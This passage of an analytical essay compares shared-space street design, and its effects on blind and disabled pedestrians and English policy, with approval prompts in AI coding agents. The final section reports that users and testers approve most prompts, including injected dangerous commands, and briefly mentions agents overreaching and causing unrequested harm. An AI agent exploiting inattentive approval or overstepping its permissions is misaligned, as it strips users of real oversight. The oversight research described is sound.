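Novelty alone is therefore a poor basis for a permanent design. A street that slows drivers only because it looks strange will probably lose much of that effect among the people who use it most, and if the designer also removed a signal or a curb, that protection will still be missing when the caution fades. Removing a cue that made people overconfident could have a lasting benefit, because it doesn't depend on people staying alarmed. TfL took only one set of readings, which isn't enough to show which of these happened on its roads. Repeated readings from the same sites after a month, a year and three years could show this if they were compared with readings from roads that kept their lines.

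## Blind and disabled pedestrians on streets without curbs

If a missing center line slows drivers, it does so because they can see that it is missing, but a blind pedestrian may not notice a missing curb until after walking past where it would have been. The most thorough study of how blind and partially sighted people manage on streets without curbs is a Dutch field experiment that compared shared spaces with ordinary streets.

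### How a blind person uses a street

In *Accounting for the Needs of Blind and visually impaired people*, Parkin and Smithies describe how blind people usually find their way. A person with a long cane sweeps it from side to side and follows either the line of the buildings or the curb. Other cues help, such as traffic noise, the change in sound beside a bus shelter or the smell of a florist. A guide dog walks in a straight line, goes around obstacles and stops at curbs, but its owner has to know the route. Blind people usually learn particular routes with a trainer and rarely enter an area they don't know.

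To cross a road, a blind person has to work out the layout, choose a place to cross, find where the roadway begins and set off in the right direction, according to Melis-Dankers, Havik and colleagues in *Accessibility of Shared Space by Visually Challenged People*. The near curb marks the start of the roadway and helps the person walk straight across, and the far curb shows that the crossing is over. Without curbs, a guide dog heads for the path with the fewest obstacles, usually the roadway, and its owner may not realize this.

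Blind pedestrians can't negotiate with drivers by eye contact, although MVA's researchers found that some drivers slow down anyway. A blind person still has to judge by ear whether the car has stopped and whether anything else is coming, and bicycles make almost no noise. An audible signal removes most of that guesswork. Drivers may also not know that they need to take extra care, since by Parkin and Smithies' figures only about 7 percent of the roughly two million blind or visually impaired people in the UK (about 140,000) use a white cane.

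### Six short walks in each of four places

Havik, Steyvers and colleagues (2016) report the field experiment in *La accesibilidad de las personas con discapacidad visual al espacio compartido*, a Spanish translation of a 2015 English paper. The participants were 25 visually impaired people with an average age of 51. Fourteen were blind under the World Health Organization's definition, including six who could not perceive light, and 11 had low vision. All got around independently in daily life, had received mobility training and did not know the test locations. The researchers told them only that they were interested in how people find their way and get to different places, without mentioning shared space, so participants' opinions about it are unlikely to have influenced the results much.

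Each participant visited four places in the province of Groningen. Two were shared spaces: the main street of Haren and the Kerkstraat in Muntendam, the street that consultants were reviewing in December 2026. The researchers paired Haren with Helpman, a conventional street a short distance along the same road, and Muntendam with the conventional village of Zuidbroek. The two places in each pair had looked much alike before the redesigns. Because everyone walked in all four places, differences in skill between participants could not explain the results.

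At each place, participants walked three routes in both directions. The routes averaged 144 meters and included a crossing, one or two turns and a stretch along the road. In one task, the participant had to cross the road, turn right and walk about 110 meters to a florist. Participants used their own cane or dog and could ask passers-by for help. A researcher walked one or two meters behind and stepped in only if the participant was in danger or had strayed and couldn't get back. If a participant walked down the middle of the roadway, the researcher didn't step in until a vehicle approached.

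Because people walk at different paces, the researchers first measured each participant's preferred speed on a clear, straight path. Participants averaged 81 percent of that speed on the conventional streets and 70 percent in the shared spaces, and all 25 were slower in the shared spaces. For someone with the group's average preferred speed of 1.29 meters per second, 100 meters would take about 96 seconds on a conventional street and 111 seconds in a shared space. Havik and colleagues did not treat the slower pace as harm in itself, because shared space aims to slow everyone down and they did not time sighted pedestrians.

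Blind participants completed 48 percent of their routes in Muntendam without the researcher stepping in, compared with 85 percent in Zuidbroek. They averaged about 84 percent in Haren and Helpman, with no significant difference between the two. People with low vision completed 97 percent of their routes unaided across all four places. The table includes interventions for all 25 participants but opinions from the blind participants only.

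| | Haren (shared) | Helpman (conventional) | Muntendam (shared) | Zuidbroek (conventional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles per hour | 466 | 749 | 434 | 478 |
| All interventions | 26 | 16 | 67 | 13 |
| Walking in the roadway as a vehicle approached | 5 | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| About to cross when it was dangerous | 7 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Thought they could learn a route here | 77% | 92% | 46% | 92% |
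| Comfort and safety walking along the road (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Expected independence (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Participants did not judge traffic worse in the shared spaces. Researchers stopped people from crossing at a dangerous moment nine times in the shared spaces and 13 times on the conventional streets, mostly in Helpman, which had by far the most traffic. The main problem was orientation. In Muntendam alone, blind participants turned into a side street and got lost 28 times.

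Researchers also had to step in 28 times in the shared spaces because someone was walking in the roadway as a vehicle approached, compared with eight times on the conventional streets. The blind participants did not know they were in the roadway, yet they rated their comfort and safety while walking along the road in Muntendam at 3.9 out of 5, only slightly lower than in Zuidbroek. This is a serious problem for the theory of induced caution, because removing the curb took away the information they needed to be careful but left them feeling nearly as safe. In the model of harm used earlier, the hazard rises while the pedestrian's own care stays the same. Havik and colleagues acknowledged that the presence of a researcher may have reassured participants and raised their ratings.

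In Haren, researchers had to help blind participants on the routes that crossed a square-like area with no tactile guidance or markings, but never on the other four routes, where the crossings were better marked. This comparison is some of the best evidence that the missing cues caused the trouble, since the street, the weather and the participants were the same. People with guide dogs showed the biggest gap between shared and conventional places. Their dogs, trained to recognize curbs, wandered off the route, and the owners couldn't correct them because they had lost track of which way they themselves were facing. But only five participants had dogs, too few for a statistical test.

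The experiment could not measure the risk of a crash, because some of the 28 approaching drivers would presumably have stopped, and nobody knows how many. The experiment covered only two shared spaces, and the students who decided when to step in could see which kind of street they were on. Three of the four researchers worked for Royal Dutch Visio, an organization for blind and visually impaired people. The participants were fitter and more mobile than many visually impaired people, which probably made the results look better. But they were walking unfamiliar routes, and practice might have reduced the difference, though more than half of the blind participants doubted they could ever learn a route in Muntendam.

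### Edges for canes and edges for wheels

A curb that helps a blind person can stop a wheelchair. In *Shared Space Delineators*, Childs, Fujiyama and colleagues (2010) noted that a level surface is easier for people with wheelchairs, walkers, prams or wheeled luggage. They asked whether any delineator could be easy for blind people to detect without getting in everyone else's way.

Parkin and Smithies describe a 2008 trial for the charity Guide Dogs, in which researchers at University College London (UCL) looked for a delineator that visually impaired people could find and people with mobility impairments could cross. In a laboratory with movable paving, 30 visually impaired people tried to find seven delineators, and 15 people with mobility impairments tried to cross them. The delineators were a 400-millimeter strip of ribbed paving, a raised strip 20 millimeters high, two slopes, and three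 curbs 30 millimeters high with different edges. The people with mobility impairments could all cross the ribbed paving, the raised strip and the gentler slope, but some failed at each of the others. Ten of the 30 visually impaired people felt confident following the straight-edged curb from its upper side, compared with 21 for the ribbed paving.

In later UCL tests, summarized in *Can shared surfaces be safely negotiated by blind and partially sighted people?*, no paving surface 400 millimeters wide was detectable by every participant. In *Delineator for Separated Bicycle Lanes at Sidewalk Level*, research for San Francisco, however, 31 visually impaired people detected five different delineators on every attempt, including some only 12 inches (about 300 millimeters) wide. The shape of the surface and the paving around it may therefore matter as much as the width.

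UCL also tested curbs from 20 to 120 millimeters high with 36 blind and partially sighted people. The *Inclusive Kerbs Study* (Transport Scotland and Mott MacDonald, 2025) reviews the results and compares them with a newer laboratory trial in Edinburgh, in which 15 people, most of them with impaired sight or mobility, found and crossed curbs and rated the effort.

| Curb height | Failures to detect it (UCL) | Wheelchair users (Edinburgh) |
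|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 13 | Crossed easily |
| 40 mm | 2 | Not tested |
| 50 mm | 1 | Needed help or an extra wheel |
| 60 mm | 0 | Needed help or an extra wheel |

Guide Dogs' *Kerbs need to be at least 60mm high* used the UCL results to argue for a 60-millimeter minimum. The results clearly count against 20 millimeters, but the case for 60 over 50 depends on a single failure. Even if none of 36 people miss a curb, as many as 8 percent of the wider population might. Participants also expected to find an edge, which makes detection easier than on a real street.

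Mott MacDonald calculated from a trial that a curb of 40 to 50 millimeters would demand about equal effort from people with visual and physical impairments. The trial included no heights between 25 and 50 millimeters, and its 15 participants were divided among five groups. Equal effort is also a poor goal if some wheelchairs can't get over the curb and some blind people still don't detect it.

Conventional streets address the conflict with a full curb along most of the street and a ramp down to the roadway at crossings, where tactile paving warns blind people that there is no curb. Guide Dogs asked for this arrangement. It works because a wheelchair user needs a gap in the curb only where they cross, while a blind person needs an edge nearly everywhere else. But it still limits where wheelchair users can cross. In earlier interviews for the Scottish study, people with both kinds of impairment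 said there were too few suitable crossings, so they often had to make long detours.

### Surveys and interviews

A 2010 telephone survey for Guide Dogs reached 500 visually impaired people across the UK. Havik and colleagues report that 91 percent were concerned about streets like these, but only 61 percent had any experience of them. At least 30 percent of the sample were therefore worried about streets they had never encountered, perhaps because of campaigns like Guide Dogs' own. The concern doesn't prove that the streets are dangerous, but inexperience can't explain most of it. Even if everyone without experience was worried, so were at least 52 of the 61 percent with experience, or 85 percent of that group.

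Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords, received about 600 responses to a survey for the 2015 report *Accidents by Design*, which preceded England's 2018 pause on level-surface streets. Of the respondents, 63 percent rated their experience of shared space as poor, and 35 percent avoided such places. Respondents included all kinds of road users, so these percentages are not specific to blind or disabled people. The survey is good evidence that many people avoid shared spaces, but its percentages may not hold for the general public, because people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

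An earlier study for Guide Dogs, which Havik and colleagues also describe, had only 11 participants but a better comparison. The participants walked along part of New Road in Brighton before and after it became a shared space, and all of them found it worse afterward for both safety and orientation. Because they judged the same street both times, they weren't comparing a shared space with an unusually good street elsewhere, though familiarity or their expectations may have influenced their judgments.

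Interviews are more useful for understanding what goes wrong. For *Pedestrians with Disabilities and Town and City Streets* (2022), Lawson, Eskytė and colleagues interviewed 83 people in and around Leeds and Glasgow, most of them disabled. They recruited people who had experienced difficulties on the streets, so the interviews can't show how common these difficulties are among disabled people. Participants also sometimes used "shared space" to mean pedestrianized streets or paths shared with cyclists.

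Blind and partially sighted participants described much the same problems as Havik and colleagues had observed. One got off a bus and walked down the middle of the vehicle area, with a line of traffic behind, until somebody pointed it out. Others found that guide dogs struggled in large open areas, or that café tables blocked the line of the buildings, which matters more when there is no curb to follow. Not every wheelchair user was satisfied with a level surface either. One in Glasgow called a shared street dangerous because many drivers didn't bother to slow down. Another, in Leeds, feared that a sloping lip between a footpath and a cycle lane would tip the chair over, though a blind person might find that kind of edge useful.

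Cyclists drew more complaints than any other road users. RNIB's *In My Way* (2025) suggests that this remains a problem, with 70 percent of respondents avoiding paths they would have to share with cyclists or e-scooters. Seventy-one percent said their routes around their neighborhood depended on where the accessible crossings were. These figures concern streets in general, but they suggest that removing a crossing can affect journeys well beyond its own street.

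### People who stay away

Many of the people Lawson and colleagues interviewed avoided these streets. One blind man in Glasgow preferred a detour of about thirty minutes to a shared space he could have crossed in two or three, even though the detour could take him along dark streets in bad weather. Someone who did this once every working day would lose more than 100 hours a year. Other interviewees chose a different restaurant or gave up and went home.

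An accident count misses avoidance like this, as it did at De Drift, and can even fall while each trip becomes more dangerous:

injuries = trips × risk per trip

Suppose blind people cross a street 10,000 times a year and have one injury. A redesign then doubles the risk of each crossing, and they respond by crossing only 4,000 times a year. The expected number of injuries falls to 0.8. An engineer would record a 20 percent improvement, although each crossing is now twice as dangerous and blind people have given up 6,000 crossings a year. These numbers are invented, but avoidance on this scale is plausible if Holmes's 35 percent is roughly right and blind people avoid such streets more than others do.

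Even if no visually impaired people avoided these streets, accident counts would be too small to show much about their risk. Melis-Dankers and colleagues put the number of visually impaired people in the Netherlands at more than 300,000, about 1.8 percent of the population. The Laweiplein, De Drift and Haren had 11 injury accidents between them in the years after they were rebuilt. If visually impaired people had accidents in proportion to their numbers, they would have had about 0.2 of those 11. At five times the usual risk, they would still have had only about one, too few to distinguish from chance.

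Field studies can leave people out in the same way. In the experiment by Havik and colleagues, three participants refused to cross at the designated place on ten walks, for example because there was no zebra crossing. The researchers calculated average speeds and rates of independence only from completed walks, so the refusals did not affect either figure. They did report the refusals separately, which is more than most accident studies do. Interviewing pedestrians on the street, as in Ashford, leaves out the people most affected. To measure avoidance properly, a council would have to survey disabled people who live nearby, including those who never use the street, before and after the work.

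### Putting the cues back

Designers reply that a street without curbs can still have tactile routes and safe crossings. Parkin and Smithies partly support this. They found that blind and visually impaired people could identify many different surfaces and used them creatively to find their way. Havik and colleagues, who wrote a design guide for accessible shared spaces, also thought such spaces were possible, and the better-marked routes in Haren suggest they are right. Melis-Dankers and colleagues point to "safe zones" reserved for pedestrians, with edges that people can detect by foot or cane. The rest of the street would remain shared, so people could choose whether to enter it.

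The strongest test of a delineator used the 800-millimeter corduroy strip on Exhibition Road. In MVA Consultancy's *Exhibition Road Corduroy Delineator Testing* (2011), 71 visually impaired people each approached the strip at four shallow angles, from 1 to 35 degrees. The strip is hard to detect at such angles because the person is walking nearly parallel to the ridges. Participants found it in 283 of 284 tests, and in the other test the person stopped at the drainage channel just beyond it. All 42 people in a separate mobility group crossed the strip, although that group included people with prams, luggage or high heels as well as wheelchair users.

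The strip's width seems to have mattered. On average, only 72 percent of participants detected the strip within its first 400 millimeters. More than a quarter of them might therefore have missed a strip half as wide, which fits UCL's results.

Barriers kept traffic and the public out of the test area, and workers had temporarily filled the tree pits with concrete. Participants had felt the paving beforehand and knew to look for it. Even so, 18 of the 71 stopped too early at least once because they mistook something else for the strip. No participant had reduced feeling in their feet, as some people with sight loss from diabetes do. The test shows that people can find this strip when they are looking for it, but not that they would notice it while avoiding a crowd and listening for cars.

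People also have to know what the paving means. In research for TRL's *Accessible public realm*, 76 percent of users correctly understood blister paving, which has raised dots and is often found at crossings, but only 49 percent understood corduroy paving, which has ridges. A pedestrian who feels the ridges without knowing that they mark the edge of the roadway may walk across them.

Designers may not use a good delineator even when one is available. Melis-Dankers and colleagues examined ten Dutch sites that a knowledge center for shared space had put forward as typical. Only two sites had tactile guidance paths, and at eight, cyclists could be expected in areas that pedestrians used. Many sites marked the edge of the roadway with a different color of paving, but none had enough contrast between light and dark to meet Dutch accessibility guidelines. Every site had problems, which a panel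 of 11 specialists rated without knowing that the study was about shared space.

Isolated patches of tactile paving are not enough. A blind man in Glasgow told Lawson and colleagues that the raised dots at the traffic lights were "brilliant", but "getting to the traffic lights is a different matter". The better routes in Haren worked because people could both find the crossing and recognize it.

These cues also conflict with the theory behind shared space. According to Guide Dogs, designers avoided full curbs because they thought a clear separation would discourage drivers from changing their behavior. A tactile strip might avoid this problem, because blind pedestrians can feel it underfoot while drivers barely notice it, so drivers wouldn't regain the impression that the road is theirs. But partially sighted people need strong visual contrast, which drivers can see too. Neither the Dutch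 experiment nor the Exhibition Road test measured whether drivers still slowed down when a street had a good delineator.

A delineator also shows a blind person where the roadway begins, but not when it is safe to cross. Visually and physically impaired people in the Scottish interviews preferred crossings with signals and turned to crossings without them only as a second choice. Designers can put signals on a level street, but drivers then know who has priority at those crossings. If uncertainty about priority is what slows drivers down, designers can use it only between the crossings, where blind people would still need a detectable edge to stay out of the roadway.

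## England's 2018 pause on level-surface streets

Blind people's organizations had raised these problems for years before the British government acted. In October 2011 the Department for Transport published guidance for councils that wanted shared space. In July 2018 it withdrew the guidance and asked English councils to pause new schemes with a level surface. Ministers cited concerns about whether people could find their way around these streets, which accident counts had never measured. They did not cite a rise in crashes.

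### From guidance to a halt

The 2011 guidance, Local Transport Note 1/11, left the choice to councils. The department's press release, *New guidance on the design of shared space streets* (2011), said shared space had become popular with councils trying to regenerate their high streets. The note was meant to help them build good schemes and consider disabled people at every stage of design. The department called the note evidence-based, but Moody and Melia soon showed that some of that evidence was weak.

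Holmes's report of July 2015 called for an immediate moratorium. Holmes repeated the call in a House of Lords debate that October and said that shared space had "effectively planned out" more than a third of the population from their local area (Holmes, 2015, *Shared Spaces*). The claim overstated the results of a survey of self-selected respondents. Holmes also said, without giving figures, that accidents in shared spaces were heavily underreported, and asked the government to classify courtesy crossings so that it could record accidents on them centrally. The request was sensible whether or not Holmes was right about underreporting, because nobody can tell how dangerous courtesy crossings are from records that don't identify them.

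Lawson and colleagues record that a House of Lords committee in 2016 and a House of Commons committee in 2017 both blamed the lack of clear guidance from central government. Jarman (2023), the judge in a later case about curb heights, *Sarah Leadbetter, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, wrote that the Commons committee wanted the government to make councils stop using shared space until there was national guidance, keep signal crossings and curbs of regular height, and urgently review the schemes they had already built.

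The government replied in March 2018 that it was waiting for recommendations from the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), a professional body for transport engineers. CIHT's review, *Creating Better Streets*, found a lack of evidence about existing schemes. In June the government's statutory advisers on disabled people's transport recommended a pause until someone had evaluated shared space independently.

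The government agreed to a pause the following month in its Inclusive Transport Strategy. Highways Magazine quoted the strategy's recommendation that councils pause shared space schemes with a level surface "while we review and update guidance". The National Federation of the Blind of the UK, which had petitioned the prime minister in April with the backing of 48 other organizations, called this "brilliant news". But the government granted much less than the Commons committee wanted. It asked councils to pause schemes rather than requiring them to, and it did not order them to review existing streets.

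### The scope of the pause

The pause's first wording covered many streets that few people had complained about. In August TransportXtra reported that the pause could delay hundreds of housing developments for months, because quiet streets on new estates often have no curbs. The ministers for housing and transport responded on September 28 with a letter to council chief executives. The table sets out the letter's terms (Malthouse and Ghani, 2018, *Shared space schemes*).

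| | Paused | Not paused |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | New schemes still in design | Developments at the planning application stage or beyond |
| Place | Busy areas with many pedestrians and vehicles, such as high streets and town centers | Pedestrian zones, new residential areas, existing residential streets with very little traffic |
| Design | Shared space with a level surface | Removal of signs, signals or crossings, and raised junctions, as parts of other traffic schemes |

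The Department for Transport later told Parliament in a written answer that it had exempted more advanced schemes from the pause because changing them could be costly or impractical. RNIB called this a "partial pause" because it did not help people who already had to use such streets.

If councils had still been designing Elwick Square and Exhibition Road in 2018, the pause would have stopped both. It would not have affected Kensington High Street, TfL's trial without center lines or Bristol's trial without traffic signals. Its literal wording would also have allowed a busy shared space with a curb of only 20 millimeters, a height that participants in UCL's tests often missed. The letter described formal crossings as particularly important for visually impaired people and asked councils to consider how to provide them in every scheme, but it left councils free to remove crossings in other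 traffic schemes.

The pause applied to removing curbs, which protect blind pedestrians whether or not drivers feel cautious. Councils could still take signs and signals off a high street to make drivers less sure of themselves, so the government did not reject induced caution.

### What equality law requires

Two duties in the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, bear on street design. The public sector equality duty requires a council to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever it makes a decision, but it does not dictate the result. The duty to make reasonable adjustments does concern results. If a physical feature puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the council must take reasonable steps to prevent that, for example by altering the feature or providing a way around it. For public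 services this duty is anticipatory, so a council must consider the needs of blind people in general before any blind person complains. According to Lawson and colleagues, the Commons committee noted widespread concern that shared space schemes met neither duty.

These duties address a weakness in accident counts, which can fall even as a street becomes more dangerous for a minority. A council must by law consider a design's effect on disabled people separately from its average effect.

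A case from Northern Ireland, which has similar but separate legislation, shows how much this can require. The facts come from the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland's *In the matter of an application by Joanna Toner for judicial review* (2017). Lisburn City Council originally planned to rebuild its central square as a shared space with flush surfaces. Its landscape architect had visited the shared space in Ashford with two representatives of Guide Dogs while working on another project nearby, and learned that blind people need navigational aids. He later added curbs to the Lisburn design, but made them only 30 millimeters high in places, compared with 100 to 130 millimeters for a conventional curb.

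In February 2010 a disability organization sent the architect UCL research indicating that 30-millimeter curbs were too low. The council obtained planning permission in January 2013 without any objection to the curbs, but blind people and their representatives objected at a seminar that October. The council itself apparently did not see the research until May 2014, when work was under way. In October 2014 it refused to raise the curbs to 60 millimeters. Joanna Toner, who is blind and uses a guide dog, said she had lost the confidence to walk around the city center, and asked the court to overturn the decision.

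The court ruled in May 2017 that the council had breached its equality duty, and quashed the decision. It found little or no evidence that the council had performed the duty. The architect's consultations did not count, because a council cannot delegate the duty to a consultant. Giving councillors a copy of the research was not enough either. As the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Legal Case 6* explains, officials had to analyze the findings and advise the councillors, who then had to consider for themselves the likely effect on blind people.

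Toner lost on most other grounds. The judge did not find that 30-millimeter curbs were unlawful, and said the council might properly reach the same decision again. He rejected the human rights claim because the evidence fell well short of showing significant prejudice, and thought that delay and cost could reasonably have outweighed the case for higher curbs. He declined to decide the disability discrimination claim, which included the duty to make adjustments, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses. He also left open whether a council that rebuilds a street is providing a "service" under disability discrimination law.

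The ruling therefore entitles blind people to have their position considered, but not to a particular curb. That right is much more useful before construction. The judge suspected that the council could easily have changed the design if it had found the research early on, but the 30-millimeter curbs were in place by the time he ruled. The case does not bind English courts, and it concerned a low curb rather than a level surface. But the judge drew on English decisions about the equivalent duty, so an English council that removed a curb without studying the effect on blind people would risk the same result.

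### The engineers' case against a blanket halt

Street designers objected mainly to the breadth of the first request. PJA, a consultancy that had helped with CIHT's review, argued in its August 2018 *Inclusive Transport Strategy* that the government was reacting to busy streets like Exhibition Road but might mistakenly halt work on quiet ones. British guidance had recommended residential streets without separate footways since 1977, limiting them to 50 homes, which implied about 50 vehicles in the busiest hour. A later official study of such cul-de-sacs found no reported accidents. PJA also cited research in which residents, including children, spent more time socializing on a home zone street than on a comparable street with ordinary traffic calming.

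The accident record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because PJA does not give the number of streets or years behind it, and cul-de-sacs have few accidents anyway. But the distinction between quiet and busy streets is sound. Elwick Square had about 15 times as many vehicles an hour as the 1977 guidance assumed, so results from one kind of street are weak evidence about the other. Bad results in a town center are therefore a poor reason to stop building level-surface cul-de-sacs. Blind people can lose their way on a quiet level street too, but they are less likely to meet a car if they stray into the roadway.

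PJA also pointed out that the pause contradicted *Manual for Streets*, the main government guide to residential streets, which the department had left in force. According to the manual, shared surfaces were likely to work well below about 100 vehicles an hour. The ministers' letter resolved the contradiction by exempting quiet residential streets, eight weeks after PJA published its objections. *Ministers respond to fears over shared space ban* (Browne, 2018) reports that designers welcomed the letter, though some asked why ministers had not said this in the first place.

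CIHT had tried to prevent this sort of confusion by replacing the term "shared space", which it considered vague and burdened with preconceptions. Its review proposed three types of street:

- pedestrian prioritized streets, where traffic is light and slow enough that drivers feel they should give way and pedestrians are comfortable going first
- informal streets, which carry more traffic but have few or no formal controls, particularly at junctions
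- enhanced streets, which have better surroundings and fewer barriers such as guardrails but keep most conventional traffic controls

The classification is useful because it separates places that advocates and critics had often lumped together. Kensington High Street fits the description of an enhanced street and Elwick Square that of an informal one, so the fall in casualties on Kensington High Street doesn't support the design of Elwick Square. But the three types do not specify whether a street has a curb, which matters most to many blind people. The definition of a pedestrian prioritized street also depends on how people feel and behave once it is built, which a designer can aim for but can't guarantee. If drivers refuse to give way, the street becomes a different type. Moody and Melia had criticized the government's definition of shared space for a similar reason, but the government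 kept the old term in its strategy.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The pause has outlasted the review that was supposed to end it. In July 2025 the transport minister told Parliament that it "is still the position" (Lightwood 2025, *Shared Spaces*), and the department does not appear to have lifted it since. Lightwood described the exempt schemes as those that already existed, were under construction or were contractually committed, whereas the 2018 letter also exempted developments that had only reached a planning application. Lightwood left councils to decide what changes existing schemes need.

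No new national guidance has replaced Local Transport Note 1/11. The department commissioned CIHT in 2020 to revise *Manual for Streets* and its 2010 companion volume. Huseyin (2026), in *Draft of long-awaited new Manual for Streets lacks 'technical clarity'*, reported that the department was showing a draft to selected practitioners in January 2026. A government guide to consultation, updated in September 2026 by Active Travel England, the agency that oversees walking and cycling schemes, still lists the two old manuals as the policy framework. The agency's current advice page, *About shared spaces*, suggests shared space only in new residential developments, to reach a small number of properties where there is no through traffic. Such streets are much closer to the woonerf that Dutch designers started with than to the busy junctions that made Monderman famous.

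The department moved faster on a similar problem at bus stops. In November 2025 it asked English councils to pause a type of "floating" bus stop where passengers step directly into or out of a cycle track. Highways Magazine reported in 2026 that the department had published statutory guidance on these stops but kept the pause in place. Lightwood promised that councils could use a national fund to alter existing stops, according to the trade magazine routeone.

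In January 2022, the department updated two documents that English designers use for curbs and tactile paving. One repeats a 1998 figure of 25 millimeters as the minimum height difference in a few situations, such as where vehicles cross a footway. Sarah Leadbetter, a visually impaired campaigner, challenged this in court, citing UCL's research. Jarman recorded that the department could not show how anyone had reached the figure, but found the guidance lawful. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects kerb height guidance appeal* reports that the appeal judges agreed in December 2023 and also held that the figure has no implications for shared spaces. A designer therefore can't cite the figure to justify a 25-millimeter curb on a busy shared street, but the guidance doesn't give a better one.

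Since May 2015, Northern Ireland's roads authority has recommended curbs of 125 millimeters in town-center schemes, and at least 60 millimeters in exceptional cases. Lisburn's 30-millimeter curbs would have fallen well short of both heights.

Scottish councils have the same duties under the Equality Act, but Lawson and colleagues found that, as of 2022, Scotland had taken no step like England's moratorium. Instead, the Scottish and British governments jointly commissioned research on town centers, beginning with a review of 38 studies. That review, in Transport Scotland's *Appendix A*, found mixed evidence on accidents, many reports of disabled people avoiding shared streets, and apparent agreement that a street without curbs needs some other detectable edge. The researchers also planned case studies of schemes that had successfully included disabled people. Such examples could show designers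 what to copy but not how often shared streets fail, so they could not replace the independent evaluation that the government's disability advisers had requested in 2018.

In 2021, the joint project's main report did not recommend a curb height and called for more tests. The department in London helped fund them and cited the pending results as a reason to keep its 25-millimeter figure. The Edinburgh trial that followed was too small and tested too few heights to settle the question.

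## Approval prompts in coding agents

Shared space removes cues to make drivers careful, but developers of coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, began by adding one. Before an action that might do damage, the agent stops and shows an approval prompt that lets the user allow or refuse it. The prompt is meant to make the user careful when it matters. It may also reassure users, because those who see prompts all day can come to assume that the tool will flag anything dangerous.

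### Where the agent stops

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness. In the process that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes, the user sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model requests a step, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, and the model requests the next one. A session may take hundreds of steps. Commands usually run with the user's privileges, so a mistaken one can delete anything the user could delete.

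The harness can pause before any step. In 2025 Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, read files freely but asked before changing them or running most commands (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs most commands inside a restricted area and asks before leaving it. According to OpenAI (2026), the user can approve one action or every action of that type for the session.

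*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Users who can't tell what the command would do can't make an informed choice, however worried they are. A prompt also reduces harm only if the user reads it and takes care, so it is not protection by the definition used for streets. If users stop taking care, the prompt only reassures them, as the painted crosswalks in Herms's study may have reassured pedestrians.

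### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent in August 2026 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer that can stand in for the user in Codex approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. Claude Code users refuse a larger share, although the two products request approval for different things.

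Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks and 3 percent of requests for single permissions. Anthropic took the low figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic screening system, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

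| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Their caution faded with repetition, as drivers' caution can on a familiar road. But they approved about 83 percent even at the start, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Many probably already had a habit of clicking through prompts.

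Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that runs longer without stopping. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so developers may well catch more dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Developers' reports about themselves are somewhat more flattering. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The samples are too small and self-selected to establish what share of developers read prompts carefully. Salerno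 and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

Anthropic also looked for damage in real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, an AI model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different tasks.

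### Approving less and watching more

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

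That is plausible, but Anthropic noted other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings started everyone with approvals, whether or not they wanted them. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

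An interruption also does not necessarily mean that the user caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32 percent holds for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns.

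Watching works best for mistakes that develop slowly. A user who sees an agent spending several minutes on the wrong design can stop it, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that this kind of supervision is also fallible. Watching requires technical knowledge and attention, and it gets harder as commands become more complex and several agents work at once.

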